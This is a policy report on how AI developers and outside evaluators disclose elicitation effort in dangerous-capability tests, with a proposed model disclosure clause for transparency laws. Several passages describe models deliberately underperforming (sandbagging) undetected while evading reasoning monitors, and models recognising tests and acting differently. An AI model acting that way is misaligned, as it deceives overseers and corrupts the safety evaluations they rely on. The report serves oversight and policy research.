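Disclosure is worse for the virology questions. Readers can't tell which snapshot of the model answered them. Anthropic writes that "several scores" on tasks of this kind came from an earlier helpful-only snapshot but doesn't identify which scores, and two pages earlier it writes that all the evaluations in the section used the final snapshot. The helpful-only copy also occasionally refused or underperformed on what Anthropic calls a small fraction of biology tasks. The card doesn't give the number of refusals, which should be reported under STREAM.

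Anthropic had also updated the software for the virology questions to support newer models' reasoning settings. With the new software, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic doesn't consider the differences meaningful, and they don't affect its conclusion, since human experts averaged only 0.221. But a change of 0.03 or 0.04 could decide the result for a model just below a threshold.

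### When the conclusion is that a model falls short

Anthropic already treats Mythos 5.1 as able to help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Better elicitation on the virology questions could hardly change that conclusion or the safeguards based on it, so the limited disclosure about elicitation does little harm.

Anthropic also concluded that the model can't replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon. Weak elicitation could lead to that conclusion even if the model could replace them. Anthropic based the conclusion partly on automated tests, but it considers them insufficient by themselves and relied heavily on people who worked with the model and judged how much it helped.

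The card gives more detail about participants' effort for some exercises than for others. In one exercise, five biologists with PhDs each worked with a specialist in language models and had 16 hours to plan a defence against an invented crop disease. Pairing them with specialists was sensible, because biologists may not know how to get the most out of the model. For the expert red teaming, in which specialists in biological and chemical defence tried to plan catastrophic attacks, Anthropic publishes the ratings but not the hours spent.

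Those ratings varied widely. On a scale from 0 to 4, two chemistry experts rated the model's help 3, comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, and a third rated it 0. The card doesn't explain the gap. The experts may have worked on different problems, had different standards, or differed in their skill with the model. Anthropic's own science fellows reported that they needed their subject knowledge to phrase questions that drew out useful answers.

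Anthropic is fairly open about these weaknesses. It writes that getting the most scientific help out of a model is "a challenging and error-prone process", even for experienced researchers. It also suspects that the helpful-only copy used in red teaming had worse flaws than the released model, which modestly reduces Anthropic's confidence in the result. Better prompting and scaffolding partly fixed the failures, but gaps in ideas and knowledge remained "even with persistent effort". Readers would need to know how long that effort lasted.

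Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold but still gave it stricter biology safeguards than it gave weaker models such as Opus 5, so the answer matters less than it otherwise would. This is a reasonable response to doubts about elicitation, but it doesn't help outsiders check the conclusion.

A high score can also be inconclusive, even with strong elicitation. On a simulated influence campaign, the helpful-only copy of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and used simulated people as targets. Both criticisms are fair, but readers have to trust Anthropic to discount low scores from poor tests just as readily.

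Developers seem to disclose safeguards more reliably than effort. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, states even in its summary that the influence test used a helpful-only variant and that other tests of the model as an agent ran without the usual production safeguards. The summary also states that Anthropic saw "no indication" that the model could develop novel offensive hacking abilities. To judge a claim like that, a reader needs to know the token limits and hours behind it as well as the safeguards.

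### Hidden underperformance and awareness of tests

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on low scores. The monitors read the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra controls its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to write down anything incriminating.

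OpenAI stresses that Astra was mostly following instructions in these tests, and that overall it broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. So the finding isn't evidence that Astra sandbagged, but it does mean that a developer can't rule out sandbagging in a model like this by reporting that its monitors detected nothing. Whether Astra sandbagged matters less for hacking, because OpenAI concluded that it had reached "Critical", the highest level in its Preparedness Framework.

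On September 22, 19 days after publishing the card, OpenAI corrected its scores for Astra on HealthBench, the test of medical conversations, because it had run the test with a wrong setting. HealthBench doesn't measure dangerous capabilities, but the same kind of mistake could lower a hacking score, and outsiders would have little chance of spotting it without knowing the settings.

In its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals, OpenAI plots how the model's resistance changes with effort, measured by the number of attempts an attacker makes. The model passes at a given number only if every attempt fails. Almost exactly this kind of curve would help readers of a hacking or biology test, and OpenAI evidently has no objection in principle to publishing one.

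Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page for the model it released in November, shows how easily readers can misread a comparison without details of how each model was tested. Mythos 5.2 scores 76.3% on a hacking test called CyScenarioBench and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scores 61%, but according to a footnote, the two companies' scores come from different tasks. On one coding test, Fable 5.2 ran at "Xhigh" effort and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort. The page lists safeguards and effort levels and refers readers to the system card for the methods.

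Models' awareness of being tested further complicates elicitation. By one of Anthropic's measures, Mythos 5.2 recognised a test and let that shape its choices in 43% of automated behaviour audits, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. The audits look for misbehaviour rather than measure ability, but a model that recognises a biology test could also try harder than usual or hold back, and a count of such cases wouldn't show which.

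Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that the company may underestimate how common test awareness is and how strong its models' covert abilities are.

### What outside evaluators disclose about their own effort

CAISI is unusually frank about the shortcomings of its own elicitation. It notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompts, scaffolding and token budget. It also reports that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics tests without a prompt recommended by its developer, Z.ai.

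CAISI sets its token limits in "weighted" tokens. Text that the model writes counts in full, new text that it reads counts at 23%, and the total input, including everything it rereads at each step, counts at 2%. Suppose an agent writes 400,000 tokens, reads 1 million tokens of new text, and rereads its history until its total input reaches 18.5 million. Its weighted total is 400,000 + 230,000 + 370,000 = 1 million, the limit CAISI set for CTF-Archive, but the agent has processed almost 19 million tokens. Comparing CAISI's 1 million directly with the UK AI Security Institute's 50 million might therefore greatly exaggerate the difference. Readers can avoid this mistake because CAISI published the formula.

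These details matter because CAISI and Z.ai disagree about how good GLM-5.2 is. Z.ai placed it roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished software test that CAISI wrote. GLM-5.2 may have been trained on material from the public tests, which would inflate its scores there. Or CAISI's basic agent may have suited it badly, since Starace found that a scaffold can help one model much more than another.

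CAISI took some precautions against the second possibility. It used the settings Z.ai recommended, and it reproduced Z.ai's published scores on a science test and a mathematics test to rule out errors in its setup. But both are question-and-answer tests, so they don't show whether the scaffolding was good enough for long software tasks. Running GLM-5.2 in a second agent would have been a better check.

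The larger gap is that CAISI didn't test a version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals trained away, though anyone can download the model and do this. This probably made little difference for hacking, because the model never refused on the ten ExploitBench tasks where CAISI checked. In biology, CAISI measured only whether the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct, so the assessment doesn't measure how much the model could help someone make a weapon. The assessment also came out on July 8, three weeks after Z.ai published the weights.

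Despite these gaps, readers learn far more about the model's hacking ability from CAISI than from its developer, Z.ai, which reported no results on hacking tests and so had no elicitation to describe.

METR also discloses its relationship with the developer, which the table leaves out. Its index lists 15 reports on models since 2023. It marks 12 as partnerships and three, all on Chinese models, as work done without the company's involvement. METR accepts no payment for any of the reports, though companies have given it access and tokens. Nine of the reports date from 2025 and only two from 2026, on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. In 2026, METR also carried out two broader exercises on companies' risk assessments.

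Developers report some of METR's testing in their own system cards. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 has a section on it, and so does the card for Mythos 5.2, judging by Mowshowitz's (2026) review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In these cases, readers depend on the developer to pass on any reservations METR had about its own work.

Lack of time is one such reservation. METR and Epoch AI tested Claude Mythos Preview before its release in spring 2026. *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's card for that model, describes their testing as severely time-constrained and the results as a lower bound. The model rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine-learning project, compared with two for Opus 4.6.

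### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to its employees'. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside the bank. Anthropic can't veto the METR staff's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

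OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

With access like this, an evaluator who can read internal records might be able to check whether engineers spent 600 hours or three days on elicitation, and whether the card left out a higher score from another setup. No outsider can settle these questions by testing a released model. What the evaluator can check depends heavily on the agreed scope. METR's published advice on assessing loss of control covers a developer's internal incidents, whether its internal agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up its research. None of these topics is about whether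 testers tried hard enough in a biology or hacking test.

In November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. A company could use the same argument to withhold details of a private scaffold or a fine-tuning method that raises scores. Even then, an embedded evaluator could confirm, without revealing the method, that the figures in a system card match the company's logs.

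## What stronger requirements are proposed, and what speaks against them?

Legislators in California and New York passed stricter testing provisions than those their states eventually adopted. The provisions would have required developers to explain how their tests accounted for fine-tuning, added software and, in New York, extra computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, and New York replaced the original text of its RAISE Act. Most newer proposals concern audits, powers to block models, or federal laws that would override state ones. New York could be the first to explicitly require developers to disclose elicitation effort, because its regulator can add reporting requirements without a new law.

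### What legislators dropped

California's *SB 1047* would have required developers, before training a model, to write a safety and security protocol describing "in detail how the testing procedure assesses the risks associated with post-training modifications". The bill defined such a modification as changing a model's capabilities "by any means", such as fine-tuning it, giving it access to tools or data, removing safeguards or combining it with other software. A developer that planned to test its model without a command line would therefore have had to explain how the test accounted for someone adding one later.

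According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an early version of the bill treated a model as having a "hazardous capability" even if the ability would appear only after outside experts had fine-tuned or otherwise modified it. If the invented developer's model solved three hacking exercises as tested but thirty after experts had worked on it, the higher number would have counted. The final text does not include this definition.

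The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as passed in June 2025, also required a detailed description of testing. The tests had to cover whether a model could "be modified, be executed with increased computational resources" or be combined with other software in ways that would increase the risk of critical harm. The bill the Senate received in March 2025 had mentioned modification and added software but not test-time compute, which legislators added within about three months.

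| Component of elicitation effort | SB 1047, final text | RAISE Act, June 2025 | Testing and reporting provisions of the current state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Named | Covered by "modified" | Not named |
| Tools | Named | Partly covered by "other software" | Not named |
| Scaffolding | Covered by "other software" | Covered by "other software" | Not named |
| Removal of safeguards | Named | Probably covered by "modified" | Not named |
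| Test-time compute | Perhaps covered by "any means" | Covered by "increased computational resources" | Not named |
| Number of attempts | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Staff time | Not named | Not named | Not named |

Both bills also required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail "for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", and to keep the records for five years after the model was no longer available. Nobody can replicate a hacking test without knowing the number of attempts, the token limit, the tools and the scaffolding. The replication requirement would probably have made developers document their elicitation effort more fully than the list of modifications would have, though it applied only to their records.

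The public would have seen much less. Developers would have had to publish a redacted protocol, which describes a testing procedure in general and can't show what happened in a particular test. They would have kept the test records themselves. Under SB 1047, an outside auditor could have read those records during an annual audit, and the developer would have had to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The RAISE Act began with a similar audit requirement, but legislators removed it before the June vote, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

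The June 2025 text also prohibited large developers from knowingly making "false or materially misleading statements or omissions" in the documents it required. The word "omissions" is missing from the current law, which makes it harder for the state to act against a report that leaves out the number of attempts. But the earlier ban covered only knowing violations, so it probably wouldn't have applied to careless testers who believed their result, whereas the current law might. The current law also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier level. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million.

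According to MultiState, Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's law, then negotiated a compromise with its sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores. The compromise dropped the June version's testing provisions, which covered elicitation in some detail, and its ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. It added a public transparency report for each new frontier model, but that report needn't mention elicitation. Neither New York nor California has enacted a law that both covers elicitation in detail and requires a public report on each model.

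### New York's power to add requirements

New York's regulator could combine them under section 1429 of the current law, which authorises the new AI office in the Department of Financial Services to make rules. The office "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if they would help safety and transparency, according to the New York State Senate text. Section 1429 does not mention any component of elicitation effort. Its examples are information after a critical safety incident, sharing plans and protocols, and sending frameworks to the office.

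A developer could make two decent arguments against a rule on elicitation. First, the examples all concern incidents or general policies, which might suggest that legislators weren't thinking of test settings. Second, legislators chose to require only "summaries" of assessments, and a regulator normally can't use a rule to rewrite a statute. However, the phrase "including but not limited to" introduces the examples, and the power to require "additional" information would mean little if the office could ask only for what the law already requires. A rule that added six or seven facts about each test would probably survive, but one that required full transcripts would be much more vulnerable, because transcripts aren't summaries.

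The office, known as DIGIT, is still new. Hochul announced its first full-time employee on September 21, 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). DIGIT opened its registration portal for large developers on November 10, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and similar laws (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Neither step changed what a transparency report must contain.

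Still, Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the Department of Financial Services has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade and may want a similar role in AI. DIGIT must also publish an annual report from January 2028, including any changes to the law it recommends. This route is slower, but the office could use it to ask legislators for clear authority if developers challenged a rule.

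### Bills in the states and in Congress

A proposal known as "RAISE Act 2.0" would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors, give regulators more authority to scrutinise how companies develop models, and possibly limit their computing resources (StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026)). Legislators in Illinois and Michigan have also introduced bills with third-party audits, ARI notes. Illinois has since enacted SB 315, which takes effect in 2027 (Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026)).

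An audit requirement could expose weak elicitation even though it doesn't name any component of elicitation effort, depending on what the auditor has to check. If the auditor checks whether a developer followed its own framework, and the framework requires only "appropriate" elicitation, the developer could pass after giving its model one attempt per exercise. An auditor who also has to judge whether the testing supports the developer's conclusion would have to look at the number of attempts, the tools and the token limit.

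Congress has several proposals of its own:

- The Great American AI Act, a 269-page House discussion draft from June 2026, would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind every six months. It would also freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).
- The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, could become the first comprehensive federal framework for overseeing frontier AI, writes Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*.
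- A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, allow the federal government to block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, as reported in September by Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
- The first title of U.S. Congress' *American Leadership in AI Act*, another House bill, is about strengthening standards, testing and evaluations.

None of these main provisions mentions a component of elicitation effort. The power to block models would still depend on that effort, because an official who relied on an under-elicited result would have no reason to block a dangerous model. A duty of care would work more indirectly. If a company released a model after a weak test and someone used it to cause harm, a court might ask whether a careful developer would have given the model tools in the test, but it would not answer until years after the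 release.

Federal pre-emption could undo the states' disclosure rules. The House draft's freeze would probably cover both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, since they regulate developers, and so any rule that DIGIT had made under the RAISE Act. Supporters of pre-emption have a reasonable point about consistency, which is a reason to create one federal format. A White House official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would undermine American innovation, and fifty different formats for reporting a token limit would waste everyone's time. But a bill that overrode the state laws without creating a federal format would leave readers with less information than they have now.

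An executive order from December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. New York opened its portal on schedule. House Democrats rejected the June congressional draft within hours, Tech Times reported, and one safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

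The federal government's voluntary testing framework, in its present form, does not create an explicit duty to disclose elicitation effort. A company might tell government testers a great deal about its elicitation, but it doesn't have to, and none of that information has to be made public.

### Technical standards

Standards bodies could settle the details that legislators avoid. Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, providers may rely on the Code only until a European harmonised standard appears. Providers that comply with such a standard are presumed to comply with the law, to the extent that the standard covers their duties. If a harmonised standard required a token limit and a number of attempts for each test, providers would have a strong reason to report them to the AI Office. The article doesn't require a standard to mention either, and it doesn't give the public a right to the information.

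In the United States, standards could become binding through developers' frameworks. New York requires large developers to describe in detail how they incorporate national and international standards and "industry consensus best practices", and California has a similar requirement. A developer that adopted a reporting standard in its framework would then have to follow it. But a developer could instead explain that it had considered the standard and adopted only part of it, so this route depends on developers being willing to adopt the standard.

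Existing documents address elicitation to varying degrees. The International Network's guidance covers prompts and settings in detail but is voluntary. The AEF-1 standard sets "minimum operating conditions" for external evaluations, including enough technical access to assess the system, but doesn't specify when testers need each kind of access, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). STREAM is the most specific of these documents, but no state or EU rule currently requires developers to use it.

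### Trade secrets and help for attackers

Model providers raised trade secrets as an objection to the EU's draft Code, and that objection is strongest for scaffolding and fine-tuning. Under the June 2025 RAISE text, a method or technique counted as a trade secret if it had economic value because others didn't know it and the company took reasonable steps to keep it secret. A private scaffold that raises a hacking score from 11 to 14 could easily qualify, because a competitor could use the same ideas in a coding product.

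This objection is a good reason to protect designs and training data, but a poor one for withholding the number of attempts and the token limit. Anthropic published both settings for its RNA design task without any apparent harm. Scores at several token limits might reveal how efficiently a model uses computing power, but competitors can measure that themselves as soon as the model is on sale.

The risk of helping attackers deserves more weight, and people who want more disclosure acknowledge it. McCaslin and colleagues advise developers to leave sensitive details out of public reports. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who can fine-tune a model and study its safety filters learn about harmful abilities and ways around the filters, and that this knowledge could help adversaries if it leaked. In biology, even a careful account of why a model failed could be harmful if readers could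 learn from it which step of a protocol to fix.

Published numbers can also reveal useful information to attackers. Developer B's score was still rising with the token limit, which would tell an attacker that spending more improves results. But anyone with access to the model can discover this by letting it run longer, probably for a few hundred dollars. A hospital's security team is much less likely to run that experiment, so it gains more from the published figure than the attacker does.

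### Cost and delay

In May 2025, a group of associations opposed the RAISE Act in a letter published by the R Street Institute (2025), a think tank that favours free markets. They argued that AI development depends on rapid testing and refinement, which a "rigid pre-deployment framework" would obstruct. They also argued that consumers might be less safe if developers spent too much time on compliance before release.

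The letter was about the whole bill, and its argument is stronger against a duty to test than against a duty to describe the tests. If a developer ran fifty dangerous capability evaluations on a new model and spent an hour writing up the elicitation for each, the write-ups would take fifty hours. That is less than a tenth of the 600 hours that the invented team spent on elicitation for a single evaluation. A fixed format might save time. McCaslin and colleagues note that many different teams write the parts of a safety report under tight commercial deadlines, and they provide a three-page template so that teams don't have to work out from scratch what to include.

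Checking the figures would probably take more work than writing them down. A false number could bring a penalty, so lawyers would want somebody to compare each figure with the logs. That is annoying for the developer, but readers need the figures to be right.

Delay is a real problem with requiring outside review. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that longer external evaluations take up a company's staff and can interfere with release schedules. They suggest borrowing practices from other industries, such as appointing one person to coordinate the review, and they think shared standards would cut the time spent negotiating terms. These measures should help, but a serious attempt to beat a developer's score still takes weeks. A law could reasonably require the developer's own account at release and allow the outside review to follow later, except when the developer plans to publish the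 weights.

### Rules that age quickly

The same letter objected to "fixed documentation criteria that may be obviated by technological progress". The state laws already contain a fixed criterion with this problem. They apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, but *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) points out that newer designs can reach similar abilities with less. One common design sends each input to a few smaller "expert" networks instead of running the whole model. A model could therefore be as dangerous as its competitors but fall below the threshold, so no rule about its transparency report would apply.

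A minimum token limit would age at least as badly. But a duty to state the limit would not need updating when the appropriate limit rises, because the report would just give the larger number.

The list of things to report can still become outdated. The RAISE Act's drafting history is a small sign of this, since the March 2025 bill did not mention extra computing. If developers start testing models in teams of a hundred cooperating agents, a report that gives the token limit for one agent but not the number of agents will mislead readers. SB 1047 dealt with this by covering changes "by any means" and treating its list as examples. That is a sensible safeguard, but broad wording is harder to enforce than a named item. The other solution is to let a regulator revise the list. ARI argues that any federal law would need an agency with that power, because amending a federal statute can take years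 even when most people agree that it needs changing.

### Box-ticking

Opponents of the RAISE Act also worried about "compliance checklists". This objection is harder to answer, because a developer can complete every item on a checklist and still test its model badly. Barnett and Thiergart's proposal to make developers justify their elicitation responds to a similar concern.

The usefulness of a disclosure form depends largely on how specific its questions are. A company could answer "Describe your approach to prompting" with a sentence like "We optimised prompts using industry-leading methods" and paste it into every report for years. "State the number of attempts" requires a specific figure, and even if the truthful answer is one, readers learn that the test was weak.

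Developers might also concentrate on the settings that the form asks them to report. A company could raise its token limit to 50 million to look impressive but keep a scaffold so poor that the model wastes most of the tokens. No list of settings can prevent this, but outsiders can catch it by testing the model with a better scaffold. This is one reason to give outsiders access to the model as well as requiring disclosure.

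### Who sees what, and who vouches for it

Tiered disclosure is the usual answer to objections about secrecy. The developer publishes a summary, gives the full details to a regulator, and has an independent body publicly confirm that the summary is accurate. In the invented hacking test, the public would see the attempts, the token limit, the staff hours and the scores. The regulator would also receive the scaffold's code, all 14 prompts and the logs. The independent body would compare the summary with the full details and publish a short statement, called an attestation.

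SB 1047 and the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act had two tiers of disclosure for developers' protocols. The public would get a redacted copy, and the attorney general would have access to the rest. STREAM includes a third tier for details too hazardous to publish.

The second tier works only if the regulator has staff who can understand what it receives. An office that made its first full-time hire in September could easily receive more scaffold code than it can review. States could share the work, so that if experts in one state found a weakness in a developer's testing, officials elsewhere wouldn't have to find it again. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel for confidential safety reports.

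An attestation could also mean either that the developer's description matches its logs or that the elicitation was good enough to support the developer's conclusion. Checking the description takes access to records and perhaps a few days. Judging whether the effort was sufficient means trying to do better than the developer did, possibly by fine-tuning the model. Charnock and colleagues classify fine-tuning as "white-box" access, the deepest of their three levels, which outside evaluators rarely get. A reader who sees only "independently reviewed" may assume that the reviewers tried to get a higher score when they only compared the description with the logs.

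The attester's lack of independence is the larger weakness. An evaluator that needs a developer's permission to see its next model has a reason to avoid embarrassing the developer over the current one. Refusing payment, as METR does, removes financial pressure but not this one. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the developer controls the time and access, the attester has to choose between signing a weak statement and signing nothing. An evaluator that refuses to sign may not be invited back, and readers will never know it was involved.

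McCaslin and colleagues mention the tobacco industry, which selectively funded sympathetic scientists. This could work even if some of them were honest, because the companies chose whom to fund. A developer that chooses its attester has the same advantage. SB 1047 had this flaw too, because it required each developer to "retain" its own auditor, though it also required audits to follow state regulations and prohibited auditors from knowingly misrepresenting anything material. Licensing auditors, as RAISE Act 2.0 would, should keep out incompetent ones, but a developer could still pick the most lenient licensed firm.

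A regulator could reduce the problem by choosing the attester itself and paying it from a levy on developers. New York already charges large developers a share of DIGIT's costs, so a mechanism for such a levy exists. Attesters should also have to publish what access they had, how long they worked, and whether the developer asked for changes to the statement. If an attester withdraws, the regulator should announce it. These measures would make attestation much more trustworthy, but a small field of experts who move between evaluators and developers will never be completely independent.

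### A model clause

A short clause could add the missing details to the transparency reports that both states already require:

A stronger rule would require large developers to disclose in their transparency reports how they ran each dangerous capability evaluation used to assess catastrophic risk. The developer would state which version of the model it tested, how that version differed from the released one, and which safeguards were active. It would describe the model's tools and scaffolding (software around a model that lets it plan, use tools and work over many steps), and state whether and how it fine-tuned the model for the test. It would give the number of attempts at each task, counting each run from a fresh start as one attempt, and the rule for turning attempts into a score. It would also give the token or time limit for each attempt, the scores at that limit and at a quarter of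 it, and the highest score it obtained under any conditions. It would report the staff hours spent on elicitation, meaning technical work to bring out the most that a model can do in a test, with one figure for tests that shared the same work. If the developer did not use something on this list, it would have to state that in the report. To protect public safety or a trade secret, it could withhold the design of scaffolding and the content of training data, but not any numbers. It would have to mark what it withheld and give it to the regulator, and an independent body chosen by the regulator would publish a statement on whether the public description is accurate. The regulator could revise the list of required disclosures by rule.

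The hypothetical developer from the start of this report would have to write that its model had one attempt at each exercise, with no tools, scaffolding or fine-tuning. Hardly anyone would then accept three out of forty as evidence that the model is safe. The clause would also reveal a difference between developers A and B. Both their models solved fourteen exercises with a limit of 20 million tokens, but at a quarter of that limit, 5 million, developer A's model still solved fourteen while developer B's solved only eight.

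The clause exposes very little trade-secret information. Only item (b) covers anything a competitor would want, and paragraph 3 protects that information. Paragraph 3 would also keep a dangerous fine-tuning method out of public view, and the clause doesn't require anyone to publish prompts. Leaving prompts out is a real loss for readers of question-and-answer tests, where the wording can matter a lot, but prompts are the part of an entry most likely to help an attacker and the easiest to describe in empty phrases.

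Items (a) to (d) would take little work to report because the developer's logs already contain them. Staff hours are harder, because engineers often improve one scaffold for a dozen tests at once and their time can't sensibly be divided among the tests. Item (e) therefore allows one shared figure. The clause sets no minimums, which should help it stay useful over time. Paragraph 5 covers new components that the list misses, such as teams of agents.

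The clause does less well against box-ticking, and item (f) could backfire. Because a developer has to report its highest score, it may avoid trying a better scaffold that might raise that score. Readers could partly detect this from a low staff-hours figure, but they couldn't tell what the engineers had avoided trying. The clause also applies only to tests that a developer ran, so a developer could disclose less by running fewer tests and relying on expert judgement. The clause wouldn't settle whether a model was sandbagging either, although readers would learn whether the developer had fine-tuned it.

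Enforcement would become much easier if the law required developers to report the number of attempts. In New York, the attorney general can already seek a penalty when a large developer fails to publish "a compliant document", according to the New York State Senate text. A report that omitted the number wouldn't comply, so the state could sue without proving that the omission had misled anyone. DIGIT could probably adopt the list in paragraph 1 under section 1429, although it might need clearer authority to appoint and pay attesters. California would need a new statute, since SB 53 only has an agency recommend changes to key definitions each year.
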